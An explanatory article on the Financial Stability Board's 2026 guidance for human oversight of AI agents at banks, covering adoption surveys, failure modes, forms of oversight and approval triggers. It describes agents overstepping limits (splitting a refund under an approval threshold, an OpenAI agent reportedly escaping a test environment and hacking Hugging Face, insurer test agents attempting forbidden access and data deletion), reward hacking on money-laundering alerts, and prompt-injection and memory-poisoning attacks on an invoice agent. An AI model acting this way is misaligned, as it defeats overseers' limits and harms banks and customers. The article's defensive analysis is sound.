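# The Financial Stability Board's call for human oversight of AI agents at banks

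## What the Financial Stability Board published in October 2026

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published final guidance on how financial institutions should adopt artificial intelligence. Much of it covers ordinary management, such as who is accountable for an AI system, what data it uses and how often it is tested. The newer part covers AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, often by using other software. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune, the FSB wants firms to oversee agents more intensively where the risk is higher and to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

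Banks buy AI agents mainly to get work done without someone watching, and every approval reduces the time saved. The value of the guidance therefore depends a good deal on whether human reviewers catch problems that matter.

The FSB wrote for all financial institutions, not only banks. Its consultation draft of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers insurers, trading firms, asset managers, payment companies and the market infrastructures that clear and settle trades. These firms are at different stages of adopting AI. Insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing old rule-based systems with AI in claims handling and underwriting, while large trading firms adopted machine learning early. According to the FSB, banks are moving quickly in operations and risk management, but more cautiously where AI would make core financial decisions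 in the front office. The FSB addressed the guidance to boards and senior management, and "strongly encouraged" them to consult it when they decide on strategy, technology and risk.

### The FSB and the force of its guidance

The G20, a forum of major economies, set up the FSB in 2009 after the global financial crisis. The FSB's members include the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, as well as international financial institutions, international groups of sector regulators and committees of central bank experts, according to the press release for the June draft (FSB, 2026). About 70 other jurisdictions take part in discussions through six regional groups. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB, and the Bank for International Settlements hosts its secretariat in Basel.

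The FSB reports to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, and the country holding the G20 presidency can request specific work from it. The United States held the presidency in 2026. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduced the FSB's announcement of the reports that the presidency had requested. These reports, which included the finished AI guidance, were for a ministerial meeting also on 15 October.

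Under its charter, the FSB's activities and decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations", a rule it printed at the front of the June draft. Ignoring the guidance is not in itself illegal, and the FSB cannot fine a bank or withdraw its licence. The FSB added that adopting the recommendations does not absolve a firm of its duties under local law. National authorities can write binding rules on the same subjects, and some firms already face them.

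The FSB calls its recommendations "sound practices" and describes them in the June draft as a menu from which institutions can choose. It said it did not intend to set an international standard, prescribe one approach, or influence a firm's decision to adopt a given technology. The final guidance remains flexible and voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

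### What makes a system an agent

The FSB's June draft set out a rough succession of technologies. Traditional machine learning learns from data to predict, recommend or decide. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind most chatbots, creates new text, images, sound or video. Agentic AI came last, and the FSB described it as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and pursue a complex goal made up of many tasks.

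In credit scoring, for example, a predictive model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment record to estimate the chance of default. The FSB noted that banks do this with decision trees and neural networks, some made in-house and some supplied by outside companies. The model only produces the estimate. A loan officer then acts on it, or the bank applies a fixed rule, such as refusing every applicant whose estimated chance of default is above a certain level.

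A chatbot at the same bank answers questions, such as an applicant's question about why the bank wants three months of statements. Its answer may be wrong, which can do real harm, but a chatbot in its simplest form doesn't change the bank's records.

An agent gets a goal instead of a question. For example, a bank might ask it to get a loan application ready for a decision, and the agent would work out the steps itself. It might fetch the applicant's statements from one system, request a credit report through another, find that a payslip is missing, write to the applicant for it, and enter the results in the lending software when the payslip arrives. If the bank has given it the necessary permissions, it could also approve the loan and release the money.

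An agent may run on the same language model as a bank's chatbot. It differs in what the bank has connected it to and how many steps it may take before a person looks. The boundary is not sharp (a chatbot that can block a lost card on request already acts partly as an agent), but the difference matters for oversight. A bank that wants a person to check a credit score can place that person between the score and the decision, a single point known in advance. An agent has many such points, and it chooses some of them as it works. By the time a person sees the file, the agent may have written to the customer or altered a record. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes agents as increasingly embedded in fraud detection and payment workflows at major banks.

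### From the first AI report to the final guidance

The FSB first assessed what AI might mean for financial stability in 2017, when the subject was mostly machine learning, and updated the assessment in 2024. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities can monitor AI adoption and the weaknesses that come with it. The 2026 work was for firms, while the earlier reports were chiefly for authorities. As background to the 2026 work, the FSB said that adoption appeared to have sped up since 2024, though unevenly across sectors and countries.

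Michelle Bowman, Vice Chair for Supervision at the US Federal Reserve, chairs the FSB committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, which was responsible for the project. Ho Hern Shin, Deputy Managing Director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the committee's workstream on AI. When the draft came out, both remarked on the pace of AI development. Bowman said that members had worked on "an accelerated timeframe" to keep up with the technology, and she wanted a final report within the year as part of the American G20 programme.

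The June draft was open for comment for six weeks, until 22 July. The FSB put seven questions to the public, most of them about completeness and clarity, but in the third it asked whether the draft struck the right balance between managing the risks of AI in general and addressing newer forms such as generative and agentic AI. The FSB (2026) lists respondents including the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and its Spanish counterpart, insurers' associations, and smaller bodies such as the AI Standards Lab.

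While the FSB was working through the comments, its chair, Bailey, wrote to the G20's ministers and governors about a different AI problem. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) reports that he wrote the letter on 28 August. The FSB published it on 31 August, the first day of the G20 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The letter dealt in part with frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and Bailey's most immediate concern was cyber risk. *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) summarises his argument that such models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and so undermine confidence in markets and financial infrastructure across the whole system.

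Bailey asked jurisdictions to support, as a priority, the safe and responsible release and deployment of models, according to the FSB's (2026) announcement of his letter. He asked financial firms to be able to respond to an attack and recover from it, and to attend to the resilience of the technology companies they depend on. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms should also be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them. Bailey also warned that optimism about AI was interacting with borrowing and high share prices in a way that could make a market fall worse.

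The FSB issued the letter and the guidance within seven weeks of each other, but they mainly address different risks. Bailey's letter is mainly about what attackers might do to a bank with powerful models, while the sound practices are mainly about the AI that a bank chooses to use. In June the FSB had said explicitly that it did not develop the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, though it thought some of them would help. A bank could follow every recommendation on human oversight and be no better prepared for an attack from outside. The practices on cyber security and outside suppliers are relevant to both concerns.

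Bailey wrote to the G20 again in October to submit the finished practices. According to Basar, he also kept the safe adoption of AI on the FSB's agenda for the following year. The FSB then published the final guidance on 15 October.

### The twelve sound practices

The guidance contains 12 practices. The list below sorts them into the three groups the FSB used in June, with the names and contents of the final version as DIGIT reports them.

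Governance of the whole organisation:

1. Strategic direction and oversight: keep AI adoption in line with the firm's strategy and its appetite for risk, with senior leaders overseeing it.
2. Governance and accountability: establish who is responsible for what.
3. AI risk management: bring AI into the existing risk framework, and keep records of where the firm uses it.
4. Organisational adaptability: revise skills, controls and governance as the technology changes.

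Management of each AI use, from selection to operation:

5. Risk assessment: judge how significant and how risky a use is, before deployment and afterwards.
6. Technology selection: choose a model that suits the purpose and the risk.
7. Data governance: keep the data accurate, complete, reliable and secure.
8. Explainability and transparency: understand how a system reaches its results, and add other controls where that is hard.
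9. Performance management: test the system and go on monitoring it.
10. Human oversight: keep human oversight effective, and fit it to the risk, complexity and autonomy of the system.

Technology and suppliers:

11. Cyber and ICT security: prepare for attacks that exploit or target AI.
12. Third-party risk management: manage dependence on outside AI providers, including the chance that one of them fails.

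Human oversight is one of the twelve practices, and it depends on several of the others. A bank that has not assessed an agent's risk (practice 5) cannot judge how closely to watch it. A reviewer, the employee who checks what the system does, can do little with an output that nobody can explain (practice 8).

The whole list is subject to proportionality, which the FSB based in the June draft on both the firm and its use of AI. Fuller application of the practices is appropriate for institutions that are large, complex and highly connected to others, and where AI serves a critical function. Smaller and simpler firms may modify the practices or apply only those relevant to them. Any firm may do the same for a less material use, meaning one that matters less to the firm, its customers or its critical functions. A global bank could therefore have light controls on a tool that summarises internal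 memos and heavy ones on an agent that releases payments. A small lender that uses AI to make its central lending decisions would still warrant attention despite its size.

Bowman had been arguing for this kind of restraint in the United States too. Randall (2026), in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*, reported that she called in July for regulators to scale back what they require of smaller institutions, and Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that she also favored lighter requirements for low-risk uses of AI. A local bank with a handful of compliance staff cannot run the controls of a global one, and would probably forgo useful tools if it had to. But in the June draft the FSB left each institution to consider which practices are relevant to it, and a firm that wants an agent to work quickly has a reason to find that the agent's work is not very risky.

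### What changed after the consultation

After the consultation, the FSB kept the twelve subjects in the same order but revised the material under them. It strengthened its recommendations on agents with the call for more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses and the approval triggers, as The Express Tribune reports. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". DIGIT also mentions new material on documentation, transparency and third-party providers. The FSB therefore shifted the balance that the third consultation question had asked about towards the newer forms of AI.

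It gave three reasons for doing more on agents: the feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The third reason is the most substantial. A bank can test a credit-scoring model on past loans and then monitor whether its predictions stay accurate. Neither check limits what an agent can do once it has access to other systems. According to DIGIT, the FSB worried that increasingly autonomous systems might act unpredictably, take unauthorised actions or disrupt the infrastructure connected to them.

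That worry had gained some substance in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Express Tribune lists this among several incidents that had alarmed policymakers about systems getting around their safeguards. The incident happened in a test at an AI developer, not at a bank, and the FSB did not give it as one of its reasons.

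## What AI agents do in banks and how they can fail

In surveys published in 2026, the share of financial firms using AI agents ranged from about half to four fifths. Much of the difference comes from how each survey defined an agent and what it counted as use.

### How many firms use agents

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of the firms it surveyed had adopted AI agents, counting those still at the pilot stage. 29% of firms were running pilots, and only 23% had moved on to wider use. Adoption was 45% among traditional institutions, such as banks and insurers, and 57% among fintechs, which are younger firms built around digital technology. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 149 traditional institutions and 203 fintechs.

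Firms chose whether to take part, and they rated their own progress. The centre warned that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer, which would raise the figure. Small firms make up a relatively large part of the sample (37% had fewer than 50 employees). That may lower the figure, because 57% of larger firms had at least started a pilot, compared with 47% of smaller ones. Nobody can tell from the survey which effect is bigger.

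British regulators arrived at a much higher number in October. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) on the 26th. They had answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey with its detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators also asked how much freedom the agents had:

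| How the firm uses agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions | 80% |
| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| To act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| To start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use agents in several ways. An agent that supports decisions may only recommend something to an employee, who then acts on it. Many of these tools probably don't fit the FSB's description of an agent, so the 46% is a better guide to how many firms let software act.

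Agents for office productivity and writing code were the most common. About 16% of firms used agents to automate customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. This fits the FSB's remark in June that banks were cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. The FSB also found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously. Firms were exploring agents to support trading by scanning the news, generating signals and preparing instructions for execution.

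A third survey, by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with the 2% with broadly autonomous agents in the British survey. Both figures can be right if the alliance used a looser definition that counted any degree of autonomy.

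*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, advised readers to treat claims of AI adoption with caution, because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on the investment. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of firms and 76% of large institutions did find it difficult to measure the value of their AI. The lack of a definition also makes forecasts hard to check. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, according to *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025). The British figure is already twice that, but the Cambridge figure is well below it if pilots don't count.

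It seems that many financial firms have something they call an agent, but few let one move money or decide a customer's case. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The uses that the FSB wants overseen most intensively are therefore still rare, at least in Britain, and banks have some time to decide on controls before those uses become common.

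### An agent that proposes fraud rules

The June draft contains one detailed example of an agent at work in a bank. A large international bank already had AI that monitored more than 80 million signals a day, including card and online payments and customers' digital banking activity. Its own data scientists and engineers then took three months to build an agent that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to stop them.

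A fraud rule sets when the bank's systems hold or refuse a payment. For example, a rule might hold any large card payment to an unfamiliar merchant if someone added the card to a new phone within the past hour. Criminals change their methods when a rule starts to catch them, so analysts must keep finding new patterns and writing new rules. The bank's agent runs continuously. It judges how serious a suspicious pattern is, analyses the context and drafts a rule. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

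According to the FSB, the agent helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year were over 20% lower than a year earlier, and the FSB credited the agent with part of the fall.

Comparing the same half of two years removes seasonal effects such as Christmas shopping, but it cannot separate the agent's effect from those of other changes in between. The bank had other fraud-detection AI, and it sends customers thousands of warnings a day through its app. Criminals may have moved on to easier targets, or losses in early 2025 may have been unusually high. To isolate the agent's effect, the bank would have needed a comparison group, such as cards protected only by rules that analysts wrote without the agent.

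The two results also measure different things, since the three-quarters figure refers to rules for card fraud, while the FSB did not limit the 20% figure to cards. An updated rule might contain a new idea or just a slightly lower threshold. The FSB did not say how many honest customers had payments stopped under the new rules, which matters because a bank can always reduce fraud by refusing more payments. It also chose its case studies to illustrate sound practice, so it was unlikely to include a bank whose agent had proposed useless rules.

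Still, this is a sensible job to give an agent. Analysts can test a proposed rule on last month's payments to see which ones it would have stopped, and the agent never handles customers' money. The main danger comes after approval, when the bank's systems apply the rule to millions of payments a day. At a bank with five million daily payments, a rule that wrongly stopped one in a thousand would stop 5,000 in one day.

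### Unauthorised and erroneous actions

The risks grow when an agent can act directly. The FSB listed these risks in the June draft. In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the draft's wider list of AI risks comprehensive at the level of the individual institution. The FSB mostly described the agent risks in general terms, so the banking examples below are hypothetical.

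An agent may take an action the bank never authorised. The FSB explained that agents act on goals set in advance and on what they find in their surroundings, and can change their own objectives as they learn. Suppose a bank asks an agent to clear a backlog of disputed card payments and lets it refund up to £50 without approval. A customer is owed £180. The agent issues four refunds of £45 and closes the case. Each refund is within the limit, but the bank meant a person to review anything above £50. The FSB warned that such actions may be difficult or impossible to undo. A bank cannot easily recover money that a customer has already withdrawn.

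An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do the job badly, because it lacks information or misunderstands an unclear instruction. If a bank tells an agent to close inactive accounts, for example, the agent may close a child's savings account that the parents had left untouched on purpose.

Reward hacking, a less familiar kind of error, happens when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to track. For example, a bank might judge an agent by how many money-laundering alerts it resolves each day. The agent could raise its score by marking difficult alerts as false alarms after a brief look. The bank's reports would show a shrinking backlog while suspicious payments continued. Staff with targets also do this, but an agent can do it to every alert in the queue overnight.

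The FSB's final guidance dropped the idea of treating AI as "synthetic employees" and asked firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports. The change is an improvement. A manager who tells a new employee to clear the alerts can expect them to understand that the purpose is to catch criminals, but a manager who expects the same of an agent may not think to explain this essential point.

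Testing will not catch all of these errors. The FSB noted that some appear only when an agent is running in a live environment, and that firms may find it very difficult to detect them as they happen.

### How an early error spreads

An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal, according to the FSB, and it can make a mistake in any of them. An early mistake often does the most damage because each step builds on the result of the one before.

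An agent that prepares loan applications can overstate an applicant's income by misreading a payslip. For example, a payslip might show a monthly salary of £3,000 and a quarterly bonus of £1,500. The bonus adds an average of £500 a month, so the applicant's average monthly income is £3,500. If the agent misses the word "quarterly", it records £4,500.

It then does everything else correctly. The agent calculates that the applicant's debt repayments would be £1,400 a month, or 31% of income, when the true share is 40%. If the bank's limit is 35%, the application passes when it should have failed. Because it passes comfortably, the agent does not request more documents, which might have exposed the mistake. It writes a summary describing the loan as affordable and enters the income in the bank's records, where another agent may later use it to set a credit card limit.

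By the end, the same wrong number appears in several places. A person who reads the summary sees a consistent file and would have to go back to the payslip to find the problem. The same misreading would also make a simple credit-scoring model produce a wrong score, but that model would not decide which documents to request or write the case for the loan.

An agent that is reliable on each step can still fail often on long tasks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors occur independently, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90% for 100 steps and 74% for 300. Real agents depart from this calculation because they sometimes correct their own errors, many errors are harmless, and one misunderstanding can cause a series of others. A bank that has measured an agent's accuracy on single steps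 therefore still knows little about how often it will complete a long task correctly.

Accuracy on single steps can also be well below 99%. The June draft describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses generative AI to extract figures from the documents of small businesses applying for credit and to draft the credit narrative. The bank reported that the tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy and cut the time needed to produce a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool assists human credit approvers, who can check its figures against the documents. An agent that went straight from extracting the figures to making the credit decision would base that decision on any figures it had misread.

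### Exposed data, disrupted systems and other agents

An agent needs access to information to work, and it may not recognise which information is sensitive. For example, if a small business asks why the bank declined its loan, an agent trying to give a full answer could attach the internal credit assessment, including the personal finances of a director who guaranteed the company's debts. This leak could happen without an attacker, because the agent has permission both to read the file and to write to the customer. The FSB also warned that attackers may exploit weaknesses in an agent to obtain customer details or trade secrets.

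To carry out a complex task, an agent may connect to databases, to other agents, and to other software through application programming interfaces (the channels through which programs exchange data and instructions). The FSB warned that a malfunctioning or compromised agent can disrupt all of these. For instance, if an agent that matches payments against the bank's ledger received no reply from the ledger, it might retry thousands of times a minute, whereas a clerk would ask someone for help. Each request is legitimate, but together they could slow the ledger so much that branches and cash machines could not use it.

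Agents can cause problems even when each does its own job properly. Suppose a fraud agent freezes an account after an unusual payment. The customer complains, and a customer-service agent checks the customer's identity and lifts the freeze. The fraud agent treats the sudden change as another sign of an account takeover and freezes the account again. The bank may have tested both agents thoroughly, but only separately. The FSB said that multiple agents may interact in ways that create unforeseen behaviour, and that they might collude to carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. Collusion seems more speculative for a bank today, since agents with conflicting goals can cause trouble without it. Agents at different banks may also react to an event in the same way, which a bank testing only its own agents would miss.

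### Manipulation by outsiders

Criminals can try to deceive AI agents, as they do bank employees. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot always tell them apart. For example, a bank might use an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. An attacker could send an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. An employee would not see the instruction, but the agent might follow it and send the next payment to the attacker.

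Memory poisoning works more slowly. Some agents store notes from earlier tasks or draw on a collection of documents. The FSB warned that attackers can insert false material into these notes or documents and influence an agent's behaviour over time. In the invoice example, the attacker might get the agent to save a note that the supplier has confirmed a change of bank. Weeks later, the agent receives a genuine invoice, consults its notes and pays the wrong account. An investigator who examines only that last task could miss the attack, because the invoice was genuine and the agent followed its notes.

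Manipulation can therefore produce any of the other failures, including unauthorised payments, leaked data and deleted records. It also makes an agent's good past performance a weaker reason to trust it, because an attacker will look for situations where the agent performs badly. The FSB added that agents may themselves find new ways to evade traditional tools for detecting cyberattacks.

Speed makes all these failures worse. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that agentic AI brings new risks mainly because of "the ability for something to be done at pace". An agent can make many more payments in an afternoon than a dishonest or confused employee can. The FSB considered it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, and suggested that firms may in some cases need another AI system to help detect errors.

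### Evidence from a life insurer and an AI developer

The FSB inferred most of these risks from how agents work. Two events in 2026 provide some evidence that agents can behave in these ways, though neither happened at a bank.

The final guidance includes a case study of a large life insurance company, which found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into attempting to access systems the agents had no authority to use. DIGIT reports that one agent attempted to delete data files. A bank would face a fairly similar risk, since banks and life insurers both keep long-lasting financial records about their customers, and losing those records would be serious for either. The test supports the FSB's concern about manipulation in particular, because the agents did not seek out the forbidden systems on their own.

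The agent only attempted the deletion, and the test does not establish that an agent would have succeeded against the insurer's normal defences. A single case also cannot show how often agents at other firms would do the same under the same pressure. The case does support testing, because the company learned of the weakness before an attacker could use it on live records.

The other event, the OpenAI agent's escape from its test environment in July, was more serious in one respect, because the agent broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is also further from banking, since an agent being tested by an AI developer may have different abilities and a very different task from one that prepares loan files. The incident does not show how likely a bank's agent is to do something similar.

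The July incident is relevant to banks for two reasons. Banks rely on testing environments to contain an agent while they find out what it does, before they use it with customers. Banks and other financial firms also build on models from the same few developers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed had workflows built on outside models, and that 76% used models from OpenAI. Those firms did not necessarily have the model involved in the incident, but a bank still needs to consider how a developer's agents behave, particularly if it plans to give its own agents access to payments.

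## Forms of human oversight and when an agent must ask for approval

Sound practice 10 is the FSB's main response to the danger that an agent acts wrongly before anyone notices. In the June draft, the FSB asked for human oversight that is "appropriate and effective" for each use of AI. Whether oversight is appropriate depends on materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB thought effective oversight must involve people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

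### The five criteria

Materiality, or how much a use matters, is different from risk, which is what could go wrong and how likely that is. A program that matches the day's payments against the ledger is highly material, because the bank cannot close its books without it, but it may carry little risk if it is simple and well tested. A tool that drafts the staff newsletter has low materiality, even if it makes mistakes every week.

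Autonomy is how much the system may do before a person checks its work. Complexity grows with the number of models, data sources and other systems involved. Explainability is how well people can understand how the system reached a result. The FSB gave no formula for combining the five factors. It also let banks consider technical feasibility, their available staff and the requirements of local law.

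The first four criteria are fairly simple to apply, since more of any of them is a reason to watch more closely. Explainability is harder to apply because when nobody can explain a system's results, closer oversight seems sensible, but the reviewer also has less information to judge them by. A credit officer who sees only the word "decline" and a score can agree or disagree without really checking anything. In such cases, a bank may do better to limit what the system can do, or to choose a simpler model, than to add another reviewer.

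DIGIT's short summary of the final practice mentions only risk, complexity and autonomy, but practices 5 and 8 still cover the other two criteria.

### Six forms of oversight

In June the FSB listed six common forms of oversight. A bank can and usually should combine them, because some operate before an agent acts and others only afterwards.

Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. The FSB suggested this where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. The bank whose analysts approve each fraud rule that an agent drafts also works this way, which is practical because the number of rules is manageable. But each approval takes staff time and adds delay.

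A human-on-the-loop reviewer lets the system run and intervenes periodically or when necessary. The FSB's example is a chatbot that answers routine questions alone and alerts staff when it detects a frustrated customer or receives more requests than it can handle. This form of oversight suits work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. But the reviewer mostly sees cases that raise an alert, and will probably miss a wrong answer about early repayment charges if the customer believes it.

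AI-in-the-loop oversight uses AI to help people watch other AI. For example, a checking system could compare each payment an agent prepares with the corresponding invoice and alert an employee when the two differ. The Asian Banker reports that members of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, are experimenting with a similar approach called "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another's performance.

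The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), two trade groups for banks operating in the United States, told the FSB that firms had found this kind of oversight more accurate than human oversight in certain contexts. They added that banks need to set triggers and have people monitor defined stages. The accuracy claim is plausible for tedious work such as comparing thousands of invoices, but the groups gave no figures to support it, and their members would save money if regulators accepted it.

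A checker can also miss the same errors as the agent, as MSP Advisory (2026) warned in its response to the consultation. If both run on the same model and both miss the word "quarterly" on a payslip, they will agree on the wrong income. MSP Advisory recommended that the checker use a different family of models and, where possible, a different supplier. It also wanted banks to measure how often the checker disagrees with the agent, and to investigate the checker if it almost never does. A low rate of disagreement may just mean that the agent is good, so a bank would probably have to plant known errors to find out whether the checker works.

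In human-in-command oversight, senior people decide how much autonomy a system gets, set its limits and manage its overall effects. The FSB aimed this form at highly autonomous systems such as agents. For instance, a committee might let an agent dealing with overdue loans offer customers three more months to pay but not start legal action. The committee won't see individual cases, so it may not learn if the agent offers extra time to customers who have no prospect of repaying.

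A kill switch lets a person halt or restrict a system, all at once or by handing its work back to people in stages. The FSB mentioned algorithmic trading, where a firm may need to stop a faulty program within seconds. Someone first has to notice the fault, and stopping the program does not reverse the trades it has already made.

Contestability lets customers appeal against a result and obtain redress. For example, an applicant who suspects that an AI system refused a loan because of unacceptable bias could ask a person to reconsider. Appeals can reveal mistakes that the bank's own checks missed, but they come after the harm and only from customers who know something is wrong and have time to complain. They also rarely reveal loans that the bank wrongly approved, because hardly anyone appeals against an approval.

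An agent that prepares loan applications might need most of these forms of oversight. Senior managers would allow it to collect documents but not to release money. It could request a missing payslip without approval, but a credit officer would have to approve each lending decision, and applicants could still appeal. People would therefore oversee some steps more closely than others.

### Why a bank cannot approve everything

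Regulators have doubts about relying on human-in-the-loop oversight, even though it looks like the safest choice. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can check 210 in a seven-hour day. If an agent makes 200,000 decisions a day, the bank would need about 950 reviewers to check them all, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. If the bank sent only 1% of decisions to review, or 2,000 a day, it would need about ten reviewers.

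techUK (2026), a British technology trade association, relayed to the FSB an AI risk practitioner's view that a reviewer who must check hundreds of AI decisions a day cannot do so meaningfully. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision checks 210 a day, which is already in that range. At ten minutes each, the reviewer can check 42, and the bank would need about 4,800 reviewers to check every decision or 48 to check the 1%. techUK asked the FSB to add time to its test of meaningful oversight, alongside skill and authority, and this arithmetic supports the request.

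A team of ten reviewers also has little spare capacity. At two minutes each, it can check 2,100 decisions a day, only 100 more than usually arrive. If the share that needs review rises to 1.5% for one day, 3,000 cases arrive and 900 wait. The team will need nine normal days to clear them. Some of those cases will be payments or loan decisions that customers are waiting for.

Choosing which decisions to review matters as much as the number of reviewers. Suppose that 1,000 of the 200,000 decisions are wrong. A random 1% sample of 2,000 decisions would contain about ten of the errors. If the bank instead picked 2,000 decisions by risk and 600 of them were wrong, the same reviewers could catch sixty times as many errors. The other 400 would still take effect unreviewed. Random samples are still useful for finding the kinds of error that selection by risk misses.

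Banks used the consultation to argue for this selective approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to avoid language that might seem to require human oversight of every use. For low-risk work and internal productivity tools, it preferred automated controls and alerts to manual checks that add no value. JPMorgan Chase (2026) likewise thought periodic spot checks might be enough for lower-risk systems, while higher-risk ones might need more continuous oversight. Both have an interest in fewer checks, but the FSB had already accepted their main point by making oversight depend on materiality and risk.

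### What makes an agent stop and ask

An approval trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which an agent must stop and obtain human approval. In June the FSB included a similar practice in a long list of steps that institutions take with generative AI and agents. Institutions define actions that an agent must never take and others that require approval "at appropriate checkpoints", such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally set. In its final guidance, the FSB made approval triggers a separate recommendation, calling for them to be clear and risk-based.

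The word "clear" is important because if a bank tells an agent to ask about anything unusual, the agent may interpret "unusual" differently from the manager who wrote the instruction. An instruction to ask before any payment to a new account is much less ambiguous. The table gives examples of the main kinds of trigger and what each could miss.

| Trigger | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
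| Value of a transaction | A payment is above £10,000 | Many smaller payments |
| High-risk or prohibited action | The agent tries to change a supplier's account number | A harmful action that nobody thought to list |
| Step outside the original scope | An agent that collects loan documents tries to close an account | Misuse of access that the agent properly has |
| Low confidence | The model rates its reading of a payslip at 60% | Mistakes the model rates as certain |
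| Falling performance | The agent's error rate rises above 3% | A single serious mistake |
| Customer request | A customer asks to deal with a person | Customers who don't know anything is wrong |

A reviewer can approve a high-risk action after checking it, but should not have the option to approve an action the bank has prohibited, because a hurried reviewer could undo the prohibition with one click. If an agent attempts a prohibited action, the system should block the agent and alert someone.

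JPMorgan Chase proposed "escalation boundaries", which tell an agent when to stop, seek confirmation or leave the matter to a person. These boundaries would depend on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effects outside the bank. This is better than using value alone because, for example, a bank can easily reverse a £9,000 transfer between two accounts held by the same customer, but it may never recover £900 sent to a stranger's account abroad.

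According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, banks already match their oversight to how autonomous an agent is. For agents that carry out constrained processes, they often rely on standard testing and a review of outcomes. For more autonomous agents, they have written policies on when the agent may act alone and when a person must approve.

A bank also has to decide where to enforce the approval limit. If the £10,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, an attacker may manipulate the agent into ignoring it. If the payment system enforces the limit, a larger payment waits for approval whatever the agent does. JPMorgan Chase recommended that firms consider this kind of check, applied at the moment of action, for riskier or more autonomous agents. techUK argued that governance of agents works best when it is designed in from the start, and gave the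 example of DXC Technology, which has separate types of payments agents for advising, assisting and executing.

Banks that buy an agent have less control over when it asks for approval. The FSB suggested in June that, before acquiring a system, banks consider how far its design allows meaningful oversight. For instance, if an outside company's agent cannot pause mid-task, a bank can require approval only at the beginning or the end.

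### Payments that stay under the limit

The FSB was more specific about money than about most other subjects. In June it listed human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a value set by each bank, especially when they involve customers' funds. It also mentioned keeping agents away from payment systems, so that an agent can prepare a payment but only a person can send it.

If a bank requires approval for any payment above £10,000, an agent can send twenty payments of £9,000 and move £180,000 without review. This could happen innocently, if a supplier issues twenty genuine invoices or the agent has learned that smaller payments go through faster, or because a criminal knows the limit. The agent that split a £180 refund into four parts used the same gap.

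A cumulative limit closes much of this gap. If the bank also requires approval once payments to one recipient exceed £50,000 in a day, the first five payments go through and the sixth waits for approval. This reduces the most that can leave without review from £180,000 to £45,000.

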